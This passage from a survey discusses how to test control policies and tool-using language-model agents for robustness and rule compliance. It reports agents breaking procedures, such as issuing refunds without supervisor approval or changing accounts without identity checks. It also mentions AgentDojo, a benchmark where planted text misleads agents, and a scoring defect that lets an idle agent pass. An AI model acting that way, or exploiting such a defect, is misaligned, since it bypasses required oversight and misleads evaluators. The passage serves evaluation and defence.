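| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 596 | 121 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 275 | 89 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 358 | 24 | 11.2 | 6.8 |

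The training removed nearly all of the added cost in Car-Run and reduced the reward by about a tenth. It reduced the reward by about 40% in Car-Circle and by about half in Drone-Circle, with a smaller improvement. Some loss is expected, because a car that must stay under the speed limit with a faulty speedometer has to drive more slowly. Whether the improvement is worth the lost reward depends on how likely the false readings are, which these results don't measure.

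One comparison drone policy, trained with a variant of the smoothing method, had no safety cost under any attack. It earned an average reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for the standard policy, so it presumably did very little. Liu and colleagues' safety ranking excludes policies that earned less than 30% of the standard reward.

In theory, a policy that stays within its cost limit under the worst possible cost attack is safe under every attack with the same ε, but testers can only run attacks that approximate the worst one. In Drone-Run, the cost attack barely affected a policy trained with random noise, leaving its average cost at 0.04. The reward attack, with the same ε, raised that policy's cost to 33.3, so a tester who ran only the cost attack would have passed the policy.

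In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using an attack that links the errors over time. The error can change by only a limited amount from one step to the next, and this limit grows as the errors get larger. In a task where a ball rolls between two boundaries, a policy trained on the cost attack had an average cost of 4.58 under that attack and 29.32 under the linked one. In a second ball task, the cost rose from 8.58 to 25.32, while in two car tasks it was almost the same under both attacks.

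Both attacks had to stay within the same ε, and linking the errors only restricts the attacker further. The cost of 29.32 therefore shows that the ordinary cost attack failed to find much more harmful readings that were within its limits.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies to withstand linked errors. In all four tasks, these policies had the lowest cost under the linked attack, but a higher cost under the ordinary cost attack than the policies trained on it. The averages varied widely between runs, but the pattern suggests that each kind of training protects best against the attack it used. A later study, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection against an attacker who cannot see inside the policy, whereas smoothing reduced the cost the attacks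 caused. A developer should therefore test a hardened policy with attacks that were not used in its training.

### The smallest change that breaks a requirement

In an attack, the tester fixes the size of the disturbance, ε, and searches for the worst outcome. The tester can also search for the smallest disturbance that violates a requirement. This approach suits changes in a robot's physics, for which developers often have no natural choice of ε.

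Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on tolerance has already supplied the example of the car with two boundaries and a speed limit, describe each possible environment by a list of parameters δ. For the car, these are two multipliers that determine how strongly it responds to steering and speed commands. The nominal values δ₀ are 20 for steering and 0.5 for speed. The tolerance of a policy π for an STL requirement φ is the largest set Δ that meets this condition:

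for every δ in Δ, no episode that π can produce has a negative STL margin for φ

They consider it intractable to compute the whole set. A tester would have to prove for each δ that no violating episode exists, and the set can have any shape, including separate pieces. A walking robot might manage with an empty tank or a full one but fall with a half-full tank that sloshes, for instance. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the nearest point outside the set:

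minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖, subject to: some episode under δ has a negative STL margin

Zhang and colleagues look for the nearest violation because small deviations are more likely in practice. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it depends on how the parameters are scaled. They normalise the parameters before measuring distance, so equal normalised changes in the steering and speed multipliers count the same. If steering wears out quickly and the motor hardly ages, a large steering deviation may be more likely than a smaller speed deviation.

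The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, such as a steering multiplier of 17 and a speed multiplier of 0.4. The lower layer keeps these values fixed and runs up to 100 simulations to search for the episode with the lowest STL margin. The upper layer then uses that margin and the deviation's distance from δ₀ to choose the next deviations. Testing 100 deviations takes up to 10,000 simulations. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones.

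Existing tools can do a similar search in one layer by varying the deviation and the starting state together and minimising the sum of the margin and the distance. However, a serious violation far away can have a lower sum than a slight one nearby. Suppose one deviation has a distance of 0.2 and a margin of −0.01, and another has a distance of 0.5 and a margin of −0.6. Their sums are 0.19 and −0.1, so the one-layer search selects the second deviation, although the first is much smaller and also breaks the requirement.

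Zhang and colleagues also tried guiding the upper layer's search by how unusual each episode looked. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, to compare the worst episode under each deviation with the worst episode under nominal conditions. They reasoned that a policy fits the environment in which it was trained, so an episode that looks very different may be a step towards failure. For the car, two deviations had almost the same distance (0.190 and 0.184) and almost the same margin (0.130 and 0.125), but their similarities were 0.900 and 0.995. The search therefore favours the first, whose worst episode is less like the nominal one.

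The methods were tested on six systems, with each search run three times using the same number of simulations. The table gives the smallest distance at which each method found a violation, with the total number of violations in brackets.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with the similarity hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
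| Car following a circle | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not applicable | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

The plain two-layer search found a smaller violating deviation than the one-layer search wherever both could run. The one-layer search found more violations in cart-pole and the water tank, but the aim was to find the smallest deviation that causes a violation. None of its 300 violations in the water tank had a deviation below 0.299.

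The similarity hint improved the search in four systems and worsened it in two. In adaptive cruise control, it found more than twice as many violations, but the nearest one was farther away. In the water tank, it did worse than even the one-layer search. With only three runs per method, the smaller differences in the table, such as 0.299 against 0.296, could easily be due to chance.

A search can miss violations, so the smallest distance at which it finds one is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest violation. On the lunar lander, the one-layer search found no violations in 30,000 simulations, while the two-layer searches found them at distances of only 0.026 and 0.020. A developer who had only the one-layer result might have wrongly concluded that the lander tolerated every deviation in the range.

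The search can miss a violation if the upper layer never tries the right deviation, or if the lower layer tries it without finding a start from which the policy fails. If a deviation causes a violation from one start in 1,000, then 100 runs from random starts have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A guided search should do better, but determining how much better requires knowing where the violations are.

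A tester who has a complete model can get an exact answer. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) treats systems with a finite list of states. For these systems, an algorithm can compute the safe set, which contains the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. From any state in this set, the controller tolerates every disturbance that leaves the next state inside the set. The size of the tolerated disturbance varies by state. For example, a robot in the middle of a room can be pushed farther than one beside a staircase. This calculation needs the model's full list of transitions, which Zhang and colleagues assume they don't have.

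### Proving that a policy stays safe

A policy can be proven safe under false readings without a full model, at least over a short time. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) defines a policy's certified budget as a proven lower bound on ε\*, the largest ε for which no sequence of false readings can lead the policy into an unsafe state. The paper's algorithm for finding such a bound, TASC, needs a simulator that can run any action from any state, and an environment without randomness.

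Their policies drive a simulated car from camera images. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another chooses an action from those positions. For a given ε, TASC first computes the range of positions that an attacker's altered image could produce. It then compares the possible ratings of the actions, as in the action certificates described earlier, to rule out actions that the attacker cannot cause.

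The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the policy without any disturbance. If it reaches an unsafe state, return a certified budget of zero and stop.
2. Take the smallest positive ε on a list of candidates and go through the undisturbed episode step by step, finding the actions that an attacker could cause at each step.
3. If the attacker could cause a new action, simulate what would happen after it, including any further actions that the attacker could cause later.
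4. If one of these branches reaches an unsafe state, return the previous ε. If none does, move on to the next ε.

Suppose that with ε = 1/255, a change of one brightness level in each pixel of an ordinary digital image, the attacker cannot change any of the car's actions. The undisturbed drive was safe, so the algorithm certifies 1/255. With ε = 2/255, the attacker can make the car move to the left lane at step 4. If that lane is empty and every later branch is safe, the algorithm certifies 2/255 even though the car's behaviour has changed. If a lorry is there, the certified budget remains 1/255.

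In both cases, the car would have failed certification for unchanged actions. Under TASC, it fails only if the lane change is dangerous, because TASC checks the policy's behaviour against the requirement instead of against the policy's own undisturbed behaviour.

The proof is valid as long as the computed list of possible actions includes every action the attacker could cause. The list may also include actions the attacker can't cause, but then the certified budget is lower than it could be. If the list is exact, the certified budget is below ε\* by at most the gap between neighbouring candidates.

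The number of possible action sequences limits how far ahead TASC can search. With five actions, there are about 30 billion sequences of 15 steps. The attacker can cause only a few of them, so in the highway experiments TASC had to explore less than 0.001% of the tree of sequences at that length. But 15 steps cover only a short drive, and each certificate covers only one starting situation. Wu and colleagues also found that neither policies without special training nor those with basic adversarial training received a meaningful certificate. Their most consistent method combined training of the whole policy with extra training of the network that estimates positions.

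A tester who has only the finished policy can test for a statistical form of tolerance, which allows a set failure rate instead of requiring that the policy never fail. GS and colleagues consider a buyer, such as a telephone company, that can send observations to a supplier's policy and receive actions but knows nothing else about it. The buyer first tests the policy without noise and rejects it if it fails to meet the requirements. If the policy passes, the buyer adds noise to the observations and actions at a grid of different strengths. The policy receives a certificate for the noise levels at which the upper confidence bound on its failure probability is below the limit. The certificate covers only the noise levels and type of random noise tested, not an attacker who picks the worst readings.

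Testing can also continue while the robot is in use. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) deals with safety filters, which override a controller's action if it would bring the system too close to danger. A filter needs an allowance for errors in its model of the robot. The allowance must be large enough to keep the robot safe, but making it larger than that causes the filter to interfere more than necessary. The method begins with a cautious allowance and uses data from the running robot to test smaller ones. It adopts a smaller allowance once there is enough evidence that the probability of errors exceeding it is below a chosen limit. The statistical test remains valid whenever the operator looks at the data, so deciding along the way when to stop doesn't add the usual risk of error.

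### Faults injected into simulated robots

Real disturbances are often more specific than noise of bounded size. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews published safety failures and turns them into eight faults that a tester can inject into a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of a robot and its surroundings. The faults include hiding the target object in the camera image, swapping two objects in the written instruction, changing an object's friction, delaying one arm, and making one arm release an object before the other is ready to take it.

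They tested two existing robot policies on six tasks, such as handing over a block and opening a microwave. For each run, they checked separately whether the fault took effect, whether the robot faced the dangerous condition the fault was meant to create, whether it broke a safety rule, and whether it completed the task. If they couldn't confirm that the fault took effect, they treated the run as invalid and didn't count it for or against the policy.

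These checks matter because a fault can take effect without exposing the robot to the danger it was meant to test. For example, if a policy drops a block before the handover begins, we can't learn from that run how it handles an early release. In a preliminary experiment, all 1,600 injected faults took effect, but only 1,230 exposed the robot to the intended danger. The robots broke a safety rule in 699 runs and failed the task without breaking one in another 370. Counting every failed run as unsafe would have raised the number of unsafe runs by 53%, from 699 to 1,069.

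The main comparison used 600 attempts per method. EAST produced 515 valid tests, and 392 of them exposed the robot to the intended danger. The robot broke a safety rule in 182 tests. It still completed its task in 82 of those (45%), so a tester who checked only for task success would have counted them as passes.

The result of one of these runs also depends heavily on the choice of rule. The correct instruction was to place a container on a plate, and the injected fault changed it to placing the plate on the container. The robot released an object in the wrong position, which broke a rule against releases more than 5 centimetres off horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically, and later completed the original task. The violation recurred in all ten repetitions with different random seeds for the policy. Whether it was unsafe is debatable, because the robot had received the wrong instruction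 and a misplaced container on a table may harm nobody. The same rule would be easy to defend if the robot were placing a full pan on a stove.

Tian and colleagues report no safety failures in 600 runs without an injected fault, and none in another 600 runs in which the simulator varied the scene at random. But they count a safety failure only after the robot has met a danger that EAST was targeting, and none of these 1,200 runs met that condition, so the count was zero by definition. The results therefore don't show whether the robots obey the safety rules when nothing is wrong. To find out, a developer would have to apply the same rules to the undisturbed runs.

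The figure of 182 out of 515, or 35%, depends on the mixture of faults, so it is not an estimate of how often the robots would be unsafe in use. Some faults lead to violations far more often than others. In the preliminary experiment, releasing an object too early led to a violation in all 200 runs, while changing the friction did so in 68 of 200. A developer who knew how often each fault occurs could weight the results accordingly.

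EAST also wasn't better at finding violations than choosing valid faults at random. Random choice produced 197 violations in 546 valid tests and found 39 distinct kinds of unsafe behaviour, compared with 27 for EAST. But EAST tried all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault in each of five repetitions, whereas random choice reached between 59 and 63. That makes EAST more useful for checking that every known type of fault has been tested.

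### Whether one combined test is enough

Given these methods, one could object to separating the two questions, because nominal conditions are just one point, δ₀, in the space of possible conditions. A tester who checks the requirement at every point in a set that includes δ₀ tests compliance and robustness together, and could report the policy's tolerance as the only result. Aviation practice already comes close to this by deriving robustness tests from the requirements.

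One definition can cover both cases, as the objection says, and a tolerance result is usually more useful for a final safety decision than a measured loss of reward. But the combined test still needs separate answers to the original questions. A policy can't pass or fail it without a requirement, and the example of the misplaced container shows that choosing a requirement takes judgement, because no perturbation can determine what the requirement should be.

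A perturbation test also needs a separate result for nominal conditions. GS and colleagues tested a policy that failed in about 3% of episodes without noise and 39% with it. If a tester ran equal numbers of both and reported only the overall failure rate, that rate would be about 21%, the same as for a policy that failed in 21% of episodes under both conditions. The first policy needs better sensors or training with noise, but better sensors would not help the second. If a policy violates its requirement at δ₀, the smallest violating deviation is zero, and searching for a larger one wastes simulations.

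The tester must also justify the set of deviations, because that choice can largely determine whether a policy passes. Every policy fails if the disturbance is large enough, and many pass if it is small enough. A violation at a normalised distance of 0.02 matters only if the lander's parameters vary that much from one craft to the next. The tester can find this out by measuring real sensors, motors and loads, but not from the policy's test results.

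Finally, a tolerance test detects only effects that the requirement covers. Suppose a small camera error makes a car weave from side to side without leaving its lane. If the only requirement is to stay in the lane, the car passes the test. Measuring the change in its steering would reveal the weaving, and the developers could then decide whether to add a requirement against it.

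## Applying both tests to tool-using language-model agents

A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary prose and acts by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file. A program carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Each part of the two tests has a counterpart for these agents. The table shows the counterparts for an agent that handles a shop's customer service.

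| Part of the test | Cart-pole | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The trained network | The language model, its instructions and the program that runs its tool calls |
| Episode | The states and actions of one run | The log of messages and tool calls |
| Test case | A starting state and a random seed | A customer's request and the contents of the shop's database |
| Requirement | The cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre | The agent refunds an order only after a supervisor has approved that refund |
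| Perturbation | A wrong position reading | A reworded request, a failing tool or a renamed field in a tool's reply |

The refund requirement concerns how the agent reaches the outcome. Many benchmarks check only the outcome, for instance by comparing the shop's database at the end of the run with the correct one, so an agent that refunds the right amount without asking anybody would pass.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning shouldn't change what the agent does, so a tester can compare the agent's behaviour under the two wordings. A customer who adds "your supervisor has already agreed to this" has made a new claim, and the agent may be right to respond differently.

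### From a written rule to a verdict on a log

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks an agent's log with temporal logic, the family of languages that includes STL. Its version works on a list of separate tool calls instead of a continuous signal. Each entry records the call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run.

Suppose an agent leaves this log:

1. request_approval(order 17), with the result "granted"
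2. issue_refund(order 17)
3. issue_refund(order 18)

The refund rule is quickest to write with the built-in condition Before(request_approval, issue_refund), which is true if the first approval request comes before the first refund. The log above passes, although nobody approved the refund for order 18. The condition is also false if either tool never appears in the log, so an agent that rightly refuses a refund would fail.

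A better translation treats each order separately:

for every order x that the agent refunds: no refund of x until a supervisor has approved x

The checker collects the refunded orders, 17 and 18, from the log and substitutes each for x in the condition. Order 17 satisfies the condition, but order 18 violates it at step 3, so the log fails. If the agent refunds nothing, there are no orders to check, so the log passes.

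This translation can also go wrong because AgentLTL's built-in condition for "the agent called this tool" is true if the call occurs anywhere in the log. If the condition is used inside "until", an approval that came after the refund would satisfy it. The rule's author has to write a custom condition that checks only the current step, which AgentLTL allows.

The checker can also run before each call takes effect. It can block the refund of order 18, because nothing the agent does later could undo the violation. With a rule such as "every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation email", the checker can't detect a violation until the run ends, because the email could still come.

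Elkoussy and Perez combine the verdicts into a compliance score, in which each condition has a weight:

compliance score = 1 − (total weight of the violated conditions) / (total weight of all conditions)

The score is convenient for training but can hide a serious violation. In one of the paper's tasks, the weights add up to 46.5, so an agent that violates one condition of weight 2 still scores 0.957. For a safety requirement, the tester should check the verdict on that requirement, which the software also reports.

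### Seven models on synthetic procedures

For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez wrote twelve kinds of procedure that use simple arithmetic tools, such as "get a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, then add up the results". A program carries out each procedure correctly, and the software records which tools it calls, in what order, how often and with what arguments. The software derives the conditions from this record rather than by translating written rules.

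This avoids mistranslation, but the conditions can be stricter than the written procedure. If the list is 8, 3, 46, the reference run uses the even tool, the odd tool and then the even tool again. An agent that processes both even numbers first gets the same total but violates the order condition, even if the procedure doesn't specify an order.

The experiment included 360 runs of each of seven models. The last column of the table shows the results when the checker blocked violating calls and warned the agent, but let a call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

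| Model | Compliance score | Order checks passed | Correct answers | Compliance score with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62% | 99% | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 69% | 43% | 0.829 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45% | 83% | 0.891 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29% | 51% | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15% | 94% | 0.823 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 11% | 33% | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 12% | 56% | 0.867 |

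DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures much better but got fewer than half of the answers right, so answer accuracy and procedural compliance need to be measured separately.

Elkoussy and Perez trace many of the order violations to shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure specifies one at a time. This is harmless when the calls only do arithmetic, but if an agent sent the approval request and the refund together, the refund would go through before the supervisor had answered.

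Blocking raised the compliance score of five models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same condition, lowered the score of three models compared with no blocking, because a stopped agent cannot finish the remaining steps. A score obtained with blocking measures the agent and the checker together. If the shop will run the agent without the checker, only the unblocked score is relevant.

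### Rules that a language model extracts

A company's instructions to its agent may contain dozens of rules that someone has to write as formulas. A language model could translate them, but a formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Short rules about the order of two calls may be easier to translate than planning problems, but a person should still read each formula before anyone relies on it, because a wrong one can give wrong verdicts on logs.

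*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) leaves the rules in prose. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to list the rules stated explicitly in the agent's instructions. For an airline's agent, it found 68 rules about what the agent may tell customers and 36 about the order and combination of its steps. In further calls, the model compares the log with one group of rules at a time and gives a score from 0 to 100 for each group.

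AgentPex was applied to 424 logs from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 48 of the 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome, it violated at least one procedure.

Most of the individual violations behind that 83% were minor. In 449 of the 723 violations, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. The count also reveals little about which model is safest. o4-mini never did this, but it was the only one of the three models tested that changed accounts without the required identity check, doing so seven times. All three models are now old, so these rates don't describe current agents.

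AgentPex also has the model predict a plan for each task and flags where the agent departs from it. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but didn't look them up afterwards to check, which the plan required. Checking would have been prudent, since a tool can fail silently. But the step came from a model's prediction, so a tester should report the omission separately from violations of the airline's rules.

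A formula always gives the same verdict on the same log, so its errors come from translating the rule into the formula and from what the log omits. AgentPex needs no expert to write formulas, costs about two cents per log and can judge tone. But its model can miss a rule, drop a condition or misjudge the log, and it may count one mistake twice if it has filed the same rule under two headings.

Sharma and colleagues checked samples by hand. All 13 reported violations they checked were real. Nine of ten extracted rules were fully accurate, and the tenth lacked a condition. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even with no false reports among 13, the true share of false reports could still be as high as about 21%, by the usual 95% bound.

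### Robustness and compliance on the same agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both properties on agents built from 15 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

For robustness, they measured how often the agent completed its tasks under ordinary conditions and again under a perturbation, and took the ratio:

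robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy under perturbation / ordinary accuracy)

They computed this for three kinds of perturbation. In the first, a language model reworded each request five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In the second, tools failed at random, for example by timing out. In the third, tools changed their format, so that a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber" or 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

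Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the listed rules. For the airline, the rules covered matters such as correct refund amounts, identity checks and unauthorised changes to bookings. A language model, GPT-4o, checked each log for violations.

| | Robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The agent's own ordinary accuracy | A list of rules |
| Who decides | The benchmark's check of the outcome | A language model that reads the log |
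| Result | Close to the maximum for most models when tools failed or changed format; very uneven when requests were reworded | Far fewer violations in the most recent leading models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind |

Most of the models performed similarly on the tests for tool failures and format changes, but their violation rates differed clearly. An agent's robustness to failing tools therefore indicated little about how often it broke the airline's rules.

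The failure test was also milder than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues set the chance of a fault at 20% per call, but in their published pseudocode the testing program then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

By this calculation, about 2% of calls return an error, and an agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of getting at least one. This may partly explain why nearly every model did well.

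Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score still combines two things:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. An agent with minor violations in 20% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as an agent with grave violations in 5% of its tasks. A shop would probably prefer the first agent, so it should ask for the violation rate and the severity as well as the score.

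### The agent that never asks for approval

The following three invented agents handle the same refund requests, first in the original wording and then in several others.

| Agent | Correct refunds, original wording | Correct refunds, reworded | Robustness to rewording | Runs that obey the approval rule, original wording | Runs that obey the approval rule, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
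| Sometimes forgets | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 60% |
| Easily confused | 100% | 70% | 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

The agent that never asks for approval refunds the right amount however the customer phrases the request, but it violates the approval rule in every run. If it were tested only on paraphrases, it would score well, for the same reason that the cart-pole policy that ignores its position reading scores well on a sensor-error test. Measuring whether its sequence of tool calls stays the same would not reveal the violation either, since the agent skips the same step each time.

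The easily confused agent gets the lowest robustness score. When it doesn't understand a request, it ends the conversation without issuing a refund. That annoys customers, but it is the only one of the three agents that never pays out without approval.

A tester who checks compliance only on the originally worded requests will catch the first agent but miss the second, which skips the approval in 40% of the reworded requests. To find that problem, the tester has to apply the approval rule to the reworded runs too, because the robustness ratio compares only accuracy.

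Dantas and colleagues recommend a measure that counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and obeyed the rules throughout. On the reworded requests, the three agents would score 0%, 60% and 70%. An agent that refused every request would score 0%, although it would never violate the rule.

### When the same input gives different runs

A cart-pole test with a fixed seed is repeatable, but a language-model agent may act differently each time it receives the same request. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it and ran each task five times. Agents still often succeeded at a task in some runs and failed it in others. The researchers attribute this variation to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

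A single pass is therefore weak evidence, even about one request. Rabanser and colleagues suggest pass criteria such as "succeeds on at least 95% of runs", but five runs are too few to establish that. If all five pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for that request is still 45%. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to that request.

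Random variation also affects robustness scores. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks whatever the wording. By chance, the ratio might come out at 0.95 in one test and 1.05 in the next. Because Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, the second result counts as 1, and the average is 0.975. An agent unaffected by rewording will therefore appear slightly fragile. Running the original wording twice and comparing the results would show how large a drop to expect from chance.

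### Vague rules and model judges

One of the airline rules that AgentPex extracted forbids "subjective recommendations or comments". After cancelling the duplicate bookings, the agent told the customer that the itinerary now made more sense, and AgentPex counted this as a violation. Another reader might consider the remark a factual description, since the schedule no longer had two flights at the same time.

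Some vague rules can be made exact. "Verify the customer's identity properly" can become "obtain the customer number and date of birth, and check that both match the account", which a program can test. Rules about tone are harder to make exact, and the best a tester can do may be to give examples of what does and doesn't count as a violation. Rabanser and colleagues include such examples in their instructions to the judge, explaining, for instance, that an agent that refuses a cancellation the policy forbids has not violated the rule against unauthorised changes.

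Sharma and colleagues point out that it can also be unclear whether the developers meant a rule to be binding. In 11 cases, an agent added up prices itself instead of using the calculator tool that its instructions required. The developers may not mind if the sum is right. Sharma and colleagues suggest marking each instruction as mandatory or advisory, which would settle such cases before the test.

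A model judge's verdicts can depend on how the tester words the question. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies as evidence that scores vary with the judge and its prompt. Sharma and colleagues ran their judges once per log, at a setting that allows random variation, and did not measure how much the scores would change on a second run.

The score also depends on how the judge's answer is converted into a number. Rabanser and colleagues tell their judge that a severity from 6 to 8 out of 10 is "high" and covers violations such as exposing personal data. But their formula counts any severity above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the weight of the most severe violations.

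Elkoussy and Perez compared a judge with a mechanical check. They asked agents where to find certain functions in 16 collections of Python code and required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. The mechanical check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. The two methods gave the same verdict 77.6% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time if each had accepted its share of answers at random, because both rejected most answers.

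The mechanical check had a different flaw. It automatically passed any reply that mentioned no names, such as "I could not find it." When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to answer only from evidence, most of the additional passes from the two larger models were refusals of this kind.

Even an accurate judge can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose an agent violates a rule in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of the violations but also flags 3% of the compliant runs. It will report violations in

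0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%

of runs, more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged runs will be innocent. A tester can estimate both error rates by having people label a sample of logs, including some that the judge passed. It is also worth rewording the judge's instructions and running it again on the same logs. This is a robustness test of the oracle, and if the violation rate changes a lot, the original figure was partly a product of the wording.

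### Events that the log leaves out

A formula for the approval rule can be checked only if the log records approvals. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules, such as "a payment needs an earlier approval" and "a deletion needs an earlier approval", to recorded runs from published benchmarks. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained event times.

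AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to mislead the agent, had no approvals, so the rule about payments flagged every payment. The rules together flagged 70.1% of the runs in which the planted text succeeded, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs without planted text. They flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs on banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple search for risky kinds of action would have produced the same verdicts.

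The agent may have had approval even if such a log doesn't record it. The supervisor may have approved the refund by telephone, or the program may have asked for confirmation without logging it. The verdict should therefore be "unknown", as it is for a cart-pole episode that ends too soon.

The order of events is not enough to check a rule about elapsed time. AgentLTL records each call's position in the log, so it can express "within three calls" but has no built-in way to express "within 24 hours". If approvals expire after a day under the approval rule, the log must contain the times of both the approval and the refund.

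The program that reads the log can also misidentify events. Kekatos and colleagues initially identified approvals by searching tool names for fragments such as "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks they detected from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Missing events are easiest to fix before testing starts. The developers can list the events that each requirement mentions and make sure the program records them. For the refund rule, the program needs to record the order number, the supervisor's decision, the refund and the time of each.

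### Defects in the benchmark's own check

Even a check of the final outcome can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as mistakes in the answer key. The agents' accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 sound tasks.

Chen examined the program that decides whether an agent passes τ-bench. The program resets the database and carries out the correct solution to produce the expected final state, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which reads the verdict only once. Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, so it compared the correct solution with itself. In this second scoring, an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye would pass the database check.

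Chen replayed the recorded tool calls of 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place (98.0%) to third (64.4%).

Such a defect can also distort a robustness result. If the check passes nearly every run, accuracy is close to 100% with and without the perturbation, so every agent appears almost perfectly robust.

To find out whether testers could catch defects like this, Chen wrote eight checks for the scoring program and then damaged the program on purpose. Some test whether scoring leaves the database unchanged or whether the order of scoring affects the verdict. Others use runs where the right verdict is known, such as an agent that does nothing, which must fail, and the correct solution, which must pass.

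Chen created 21 defective versions of the program and tried each on three sets of tasks, giving 63 combinations. The checks detected 54 of the 57 combinations in which the defective version demonstrably behaved differently from the original, and 56 of all 63. The three misses among the 57 all involved the same defect, in which the scoring program hides its own internal errors, so the check meant to catch the defect is wrongly treated as not applicable. The checks raised no alarms on the original program.

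The checks found 54 of the 57 defects that Chen thought of, but this rate doesn't predict how many unknown defects they would find. Chen gives one example of a defect they miss, which is that the scoring program accepts a required number anywhere in the agent's reply, even inside a longer number. An agent that should have reported a refund of 50 could therefore pass by reporting 150.

Runs with known answers are easy to make for a compliance rule too. For the refund rule, a tester can write four short logs by hand: one with an approved refund, one with an unapproved refund, one in which the supervisor approved a different order, and one in which the approval came after the refund. The first should pass and the other three should fail. The Before condition described earlier would wrongly pass the log in which the supervisor approved a different order.
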